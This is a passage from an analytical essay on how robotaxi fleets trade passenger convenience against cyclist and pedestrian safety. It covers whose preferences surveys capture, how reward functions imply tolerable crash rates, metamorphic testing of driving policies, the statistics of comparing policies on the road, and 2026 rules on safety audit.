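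Contissa and colleagues give an example of when this argument works. A car can go straight, with a 90 per cent chance of killing one pedestrian, or swerve, with a 60 per cent chance of killing each of three passers-by. Someone equally likely to be any of the four people would have a 22.5 per cent chance of dying if the car went straight and a 45 per cent chance if it swerved, so she would want it to go straight.

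In real traffic, the argument has the same weakness as Berkey's, because regular cyclists know which position they will be in. Suppose nine road users in ten travel by car and one cycles, and each has a risk of 10 units. A new policy lowers the risk to car occupants to 4 and raises the risk to cyclists to 12. The average falls from 10 to 4.8, so someone who didn't know whether she would drive or cycle would accept the policy, but a regular cyclist would have good reason to refuse. It is much safer to presume consent when a policy leaves every group better off, though cyclists could still object if nearly all the benefit went to passengers.

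A rule may be wrong even if it benefits everyone. Bracanović recalls the philosopher John Harris's "survival lottery", in which a computer picks a healthy person at random and doctors kill him to save two or more patients who need organs. The scheme could lower everyone's chance of dying early, yet most people would think it violates the victim's rights. A rule that steers a car into a bystander on the pavement to save two people in the road looks uncomfortably similar.

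Unlike swerving into a bystander, moving ten centimetres away from a cyclist doesn't select anyone to be killed. But across a large fleet, such small shifts will predictably injure somebody, so a defender of rights has to explain why they are permissible and the swerve is not. A plausible answer is that everyone on the road may impose a modest risk on others if they take due care and the risk stays below a limit that applies to all. On that view, rights rule out targeting bystanders, choosing victims by personal characteristics (which German law already forbids) and exceeding the limit. The remaining choices can be based on public preferences, including how much time a fleet should give up to make cyclists safer.

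### People missing from the samples

Most of the surveys sampled people who were easy to reach, such as website visitors or students on a campus. Rafiee recruited adults through SurveyMonkey, and even Krügel and Uhl's matched German sample excluded the many people who failed the control questions.

Children are left out of almost all efforts to elicit values, although they walk, cycle and may one day ride alone. Adults can only partly answer for them. Monash Lens' *The case for coding automated vehicles with human values* describes an Australian study in which 42 per cent of participants would "never" send their unaccompanied children in an automated vehicle, and 7 per cent "definitely" would. These answers show how cautious the adults are, but not how much extra room a ten-year-old on a bicycle would like a vehicle to leave.

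Disabled people have interests that a general survey may not reveal. A wheelchair user may need longer to cross the road or get into a taxi, and a blind pedestrian can't see whether a car has begun to slow down. The Moral Machine's 20 characters included athletes and executives but nobody in a wheelchair. A larger sample of the same kind would not solve the problem. If a survey of 1,000 people includes 20 wheelchair users, the margin of error for their answers is about 22 percentage points. Researchers would have to recruit about 385 wheelchair users to bring it down to five.

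National samples include residents who never ride, but too few from any affected street to influence the result. Suppose 20 people in a sample of 1,000 live on streets that robotaxis use as short cuts. If all 20 oppose the practice and 60 per cent of the others support it, it passes with 588 votes. Researchers could give the 20 more weight because they bear the noise and danger. The sampling method can't determine how much more, which is one of the moral decisions that Baum and Slavkovik describe.

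Noothigattu and colleagues mention a project in which some of them helped the Pittsburgh charity 412 Food Rescue design a system for allocating donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, recruited because they had a stake in the decision. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and models of their preferences predicted about 90 per cent of their answers. A city could do the same for a fleet, with separate groups of passengers, cyclists, disabled people, parents and residents. It could publish each group's weights before combining them, so that cyclists, for example, could see how far the final policy differed from what they asked for.

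## Can anyone check which values a fleet acts on

Even if a city publishes the weights that cyclists and passengers agreed on and the operator adopts all of them, the cars might still pass cyclists too closely. Several pieces of software translate the weights into driving, and an error in any piece can change the weights' effect. Cyclists, or officials acting for them, therefore need a way to check how the cars actually drive.

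### Where a value can get lost

A planner that gives pedestrians a large weight applies it only to objects that the software has labelled as pedestrians. If an object has a 10 per cent chance of being a pedestrian and a 90 per cent chance of being a plastic bag, software that picks the likelier label calls it a bag, and the car drives on whatever the weight. Picking the likelier label treats both possible mistakes as equally bad. If missing a pedestrian is 20 times worse than braking for a bag, calling the object a bag has an expected harm of 0.1 × 20 = 2, while calling it a pedestrian has an expected harm of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the car should brake. *What should AI see?* (2022) treats deciding how bad each mistake is as a moral choice and argues that recognising the trade-off opens it to scrutiny.

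Software also detects some people less reliably than others. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors and found that they were significantly worse at detecting children. It also found differences between men and women at night, but no overall gap by skin tone. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h detects an adult 30 metres ahead but a child only 15 metres ahead. With the braking assumed earlier, it stops for the adult and hits the child at about 32 km/h. The car's cost function may weight both equally, so nobody would find the difference by reading it.

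The next risk is a wrong prediction. *Evaluating Human Trajectory Prediction with Metamorphic Testing* (Spieker and Gotlieb, 2024) points out that no forecast of a person's path exactly matches what the person then does. Suppose a legislature has set a ceiling of 2 in 10 million on the risk of injuring a cyclist, and a close pass carries a risk of 4 in 10 million. If the software assumes that cyclists ride in a perfectly straight line, it may estimate the risk at 1 in 10 million and allow the pass. The car would then exceed the ceiling on every such pass, even though the ceiling is in its code.

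A simplified model of risk or harm can have a similar effect. The Munich planner scores death and serious injury almost alike, regardless of what the public thinks of the difference. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) criticizes recent planners for calculating risk only from the automated vehicle's perspective. A cyclist doesn't know what the car is about to do, so the situation may be riskier from her perspective than the car's software estimates. The study's planner can calculate risk from the perspectives of different road users, and the results generally differed.

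A learned planner may contain no readable weights, and a software update can invalidate an earlier check. Suppose a planner assigns squeezing past a cyclist a penalty of 5 points, all for estimated risk, and waiting a penalty of 4, so the car waits. A new prediction network then halves the risk estimate. The penalty for squeezing past falls to 2.5 points and the car goes, although a regulator who compared the old and new weights would find them identical.

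### The crash rate a reward function accepts

Where a reward function exists, an outsider can work out one of its values without driving a mile. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, compare three outcomes: a car completes its trip, stays parked, or crashes halfway. They look for the probability of success, *p*, at which driving and staying parked have the same expected score:

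*G*(parked) = *p* × *G*(success) + (1 − *p*) × *G*(crash)

*G* is the total reward for an outcome. If a car crashes more often than this indifference point allows, the reward function scores it below one that never leaves its parking space. The researchers convert *p* into a distance:

kilometres per collision = [*p* / (1 − *p*) + 0.5] × length of the trip

The fraction is the number of successful trips for each crash, and the 0.5 is the half trip before the crash.

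Suppose a reward function gives 10 points per kilometre, nothing for staying parked and a penalty of 1,000 points for a collision. A successful ten-kilometre trip earns 100 points, and a crash halfway scores 50 − 1,000 = −950. It takes 9.5 successful trips to offset one crash, so driving breaks even with staying parked at one collision every 100 kilometres. To raise that break-even distance to a million kilometres, the engineer would have to set the penalty at 10 million points. With a penalty below 50 points, even a certain crash halfway would score higher than staying parked.

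Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten in detail. Nine of the ten gave enough information for the calculation, and seven of those nine reward functions scored the crash above staying parked. Even the strictest of the nine would have rated a car acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as the researchers' estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. One of the nine was for a racing game, which the researchers say should not be judged by road standards. All nine were research systems, so the result doesn't show that any company's taxis take such risks.

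A developer might defend a low crash penalty on the grounds that software that loses millions of points per crash early in training may learn never to move. The researchers reply that a developer can start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

Eight of the research teams in the review explained how they designed their reward, and all eight had adjusted it by trial and error until the car drove satisfactorily. The resulting penalty was chosen because it made training work, so it is a poor guide to how much risk anyone thought acceptable. Only one of the ten papers studied in detail described its learning problem fully. Knox and colleagues had to get the missing details from the other nine teams, and an outsider can't count on a company to provide them.

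Later work has similar problems. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that developers either set a collision penalty by hand or calculated it from the damage or the speed of impact, and that no safety standard defined safety in a form they could use in a reward function. In *Efficient and Generalized end-to-end Autonomous Driving System with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the basic reward at each time step is the car's speed in metres per second minus 0.1, and a collision subtracts 200. Without the steering and smoothness terms, a car driving straight at 8 metres per second gets 7.9 points per step and a parked car loses 0.1. After 25 steps, the moving car is 200 points ahead, which is enough to offset a collision.

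The version used in the experiments deducts another 200 points for every step on which the car is too close to a collision ahead, the same penalty as for the crash itself. If ten such steps precede the crash, the penalties total 2,200 points, which 275 steps of driving offset. Assuming ten steps per second, that takes less than half a minute.

*Beyond Policy Support* (October 2026) replaces the whole score for a 3.2-second stretch of driving with −5 if the car hits anything or leaves the drivable area by more than half a metre. A car that mounts an empty verge to avoid a child therefore gets the same score as one that hits the child. Anyone can find this flaw in a few minutes because the formula is public.

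### Changing one thing at a time

If a planner has no formula, or its owner won't show it, an inspector can still test how the car behaves. In a metamorphic test, the inspector changes one detail of a scene and checks whether the car's speed or path changes as it should, without needing to know the right speed or path. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) lists rules for such changes in simulated driving. For example, the car should slow down if the inspector adds a pedestrian at the roadside. *Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to unavoidable collisions. Because no moral theory is universally accepted, it derives its rules from principles that earlier moral experiments and social science suggest are widely shared.

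The same kind of test can reveal a trade-off. An inspector could simulate a cyclist on a narrow road and vary only how long the car would have to wait to give the cyclist another half metre of room. If the car waits four seconds but not six, it values the half metre at between four and six seconds of delay in that scene. Inverse reinforcement learning applies this reasoning to human drivers, and the reasoning works just as well on a planner with no readable weights. Replacing the cyclist with a child, or with a cyclist towing a trailer, would show whether the trade-off depends on who is at risk.

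Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, ran a test of this kind on six publicly released driving policies. They took 246 real scenes from Singapore with a pedestrian near the car's path and edited the pedestrian out of each one. They compared the path each policy planned with and without the pedestrian. In many scenes the car had been stationary, so they also told the policies that it was moving at 4 or 8 metres per second.

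That gave 4,428 combinations of scene, speed and policy. In 787 of them, the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of where the pedestrian would have been, so adding the pedestrian should have changed the plan. Yang and colleagues counted a response as avoidance if the plan moved by at least half a metre and gained at least half a metre of average clearance. Only 15 of the 787 responses (1.9 per cent) met this test. In a separate comparison, making the picture look like night moved every policy's plan further than removing the pedestrian did.

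Some of the policies nevertheless seemed safe. One rarely came near a pedestrian because its planned paths were only half as long as the human driver's. It would score well on a collision count, but it might stop being safe as soon as an update made it drive further.

The study's policies planned from recorded scenes and never controlled a car, so nobody knows whether they would have reacted a moment later. The images were also edited, and an independent detector still found a pedestrian in 8.5 per cent of those edited to remove one. None of the six policies is known to run a commercial taxi service. The method needs little data, though. A few dozen frames were enough to measure how far a policy planned to drive or how much the lighting affected it, but measuring its response to danger took hundreds.

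Investigators can also test how a car's program would have acted if the circumstances of a crash had been different. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (2023) gives the example of checking whether a car that hit a pedestrian hidden by a truck would have braked more sharply if it had been warned. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) examines a similar simulated case, in which the original run didn't provide enough evidence to judge the car's policy. After varying the scene, including how cautious the pedestrian was, the researchers concluded that the policy showed what they define as intentional behaviour towards hitting the pedestrian. Investigators could do this for a real fleet only if the operator had kept the software version that was running at the time of the crash.

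### How many miles would settle it

Some people would rather judge a fleet by its record on the road. Suppose two policies differ only in how much room they leave cyclists. Under the safer one, a cyclist suffers an injury every 2 million miles, and under the other, injuries are 20 per cent more frequent. An analyst wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if there is none. The expected number of injuries needed under the safer policy is about:

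*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + 1.2) / 0.2² ≈ 430

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for a 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power. The term 1 + 1.2 allows for chance variation in both counts, and 0.2 is the difference to be detected. At one injury per 2 million miles, vehicles would have to drive about 860 million miles under each policy.

Philip Koopman gave a similar figure, telling The New Republic that Waymo's cars would need to drive a billion miles before anyone could judge their effect on deaths. Injuries are far more common than deaths, but a modest difference between two policies is hard to detect in either.

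| Extra injuries under the second policy | Miles needed for each policy |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | about 160 million |
| 20 per cent | about 860 million |
| 10 per cent | about 3.3 billion |

If each car drove 50,000 miles a year and half the fleet used each policy, detecting the 20 per cent difference would take almost nine years with a fleet of 4,000 and less than two with a fleet of 20,000. The largest operators may therefore eventually have enough data. But they would have to leave both policies unchanged during the comparison, and cyclists would suffer about 950 injuries in that time.

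Passing distance is much easier to measure. Suppose the gap to cyclists varies from pass to pass with a standard deviation of 30 centimetres. Detecting an average difference of ten centimetres, with the same chances of error, requires about 140 passes under each policy. A single car that passes 20 cyclists a day reaches that number in a week. A regulator could quickly establish whether cars leave the room that the public asked for. Estimating how many injuries those ten centimetres prevent would require a model or a very long period of observation.

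### What the rules require in 2026

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated vehicles, which should take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, monitor and report its performance after deployment, and store safety data for oversight, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The Department for Transport adds that they must submit a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence.

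The forum voted on the same text under two agreements. Countries in the older agreement accept one another's approvals. The United States, Canada and China voted under the other, which has no such arrangement (The Korea Herald, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*). The European Union also backed the rules. Its 2022 ban on weighing people by personal characteristics rules out one kind of trade-off but doesn't require companies to state the trade-offs they do make.

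In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act requires the government to assess the self-driving fleet's performance every year and provides for powers to monitor safety data and investigate incidents. Many of its provisions were not yet in force at the start of 2026, according to Mondaq's *Robotaxis, ADAS And The Regulatory Framework For Self-driving Vehicles In Great Britain*. Respondents to the government's call for evidence suggested "transparent and risk-based decision taking" as a behaviour for automated vehicles, but the draft safety statement did not make it a principle. The law firm Lewis Silkin reports that the government also decided explainability didn't need a separate principle. Clinch and Chamberlayne note that the draft doesn't expressly address data collection or monitoring, though other parts of the framework may.

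According to the Department for Transport's *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* (2026), the permit rules for driverless passenger services that the government put before Parliament in April allow operators' information to be shared more widely with emergency responders. This sharing should help a fire crew deal with a stationary taxi, but it won't help a cyclist find out how the taxi drives.

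The United States has no federal performance standard for automated vehicles yet. *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (Tsipursky, 2026) reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration said in July that it was speeding up work on the first. When Knox and colleagues wrote, California required companies to report collisions and the miles driven per disengagement. A disengagement occurs when the automated system switches off or a safety driver takes over. Such figures cover distance and one kind of bad event, and a company can improve its disengagement figure by telling safety drivers to intervene less.

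China is drafting mandatory national standards with more detailed technical requirements than the UN rules, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

As these accounts describe them, none of the rules requires an operator to state how much risk to a cyclist it accepts to save a passenger a minute. The sixth principle in the British draft comes closest, because to judge whether an increase in risk to one group is "disproportionate", an official needs to know how risk is divided between groups. But the official could ask for crash figures alone, and the principle doesn't require the company to publish anything.

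### Secrecy and audit

Operators have several reasons to keep their trade-offs private. A planner takes years of expensive work to build, and a competitor could learn from its cost function. A published weight can also mislead, because the same weight produces different driving when the prediction software changes. Pedestrians who knew exactly when a car would give way could exploit it. A company that recorded how many minutes of delay it would accept to prevent an injury could expect an injured person's lawyer to cite the figure in court, while a rival that never calculated one would have no such figure to disclose.

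The risk of lawsuits is also a reason to regulate. If only the company that states its trade-off can be sued over it, companies will avoid stating them. Requiring every operator to state its trade-off would remove that disadvantage. Weights can mislead, but that is a reason to test the whole car after each change rather than leave it unexamined.

The industry prefers standards based on behaviour. techUK supports the British government's decision to avoid numerical targets and wants officials to apply the principles flexibly and in context. Flexibility makes sense when a car crosses a line to let an ambulance through, but it makes audits harder because an inspector can't fail a car without knowing what the standard requires in that situation.

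One reason for independent audit is that manufacturers write their own safety cases. Some respondents to the British call for evidence objected that the government relied too heavily on these, and compared this unfavourably with how it licenses human drivers and regulates medicines. The Department for Transport reports that others asked for published data, a clear audit trail, mandatory reports of near misses, and a new authorisation after major changes. Of the 80 responses, 11 came from vehicle developers and operators and 11 from safety and road-user groups, but no disability group took part.

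An audit doesn't have to make the code public. Tsipursky, who wants clear limits on what robotaxis may do, thinks regulators don't need to see every line of software. He proposes a plain-language "safety contract" that tells road users how the cars behave around cyclists, school buses, emergency crews and blocked lanes. Tests would have to check that the cars follow the contract, or road users would have only the company's word. Before each major update, an inspector could run a fixed set of simulated scenes, plus some the company had never seen, so that engineers couldn't train the software to pass. Where a cost function exists, the inspector could read it in confidence and calculate the crash rate it allows.

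The public would then need only the results, so an operator could keep its software secret and still publish how much room its cars leave cyclists, how long they wait before passing, and how much each figure changed with the latest update.
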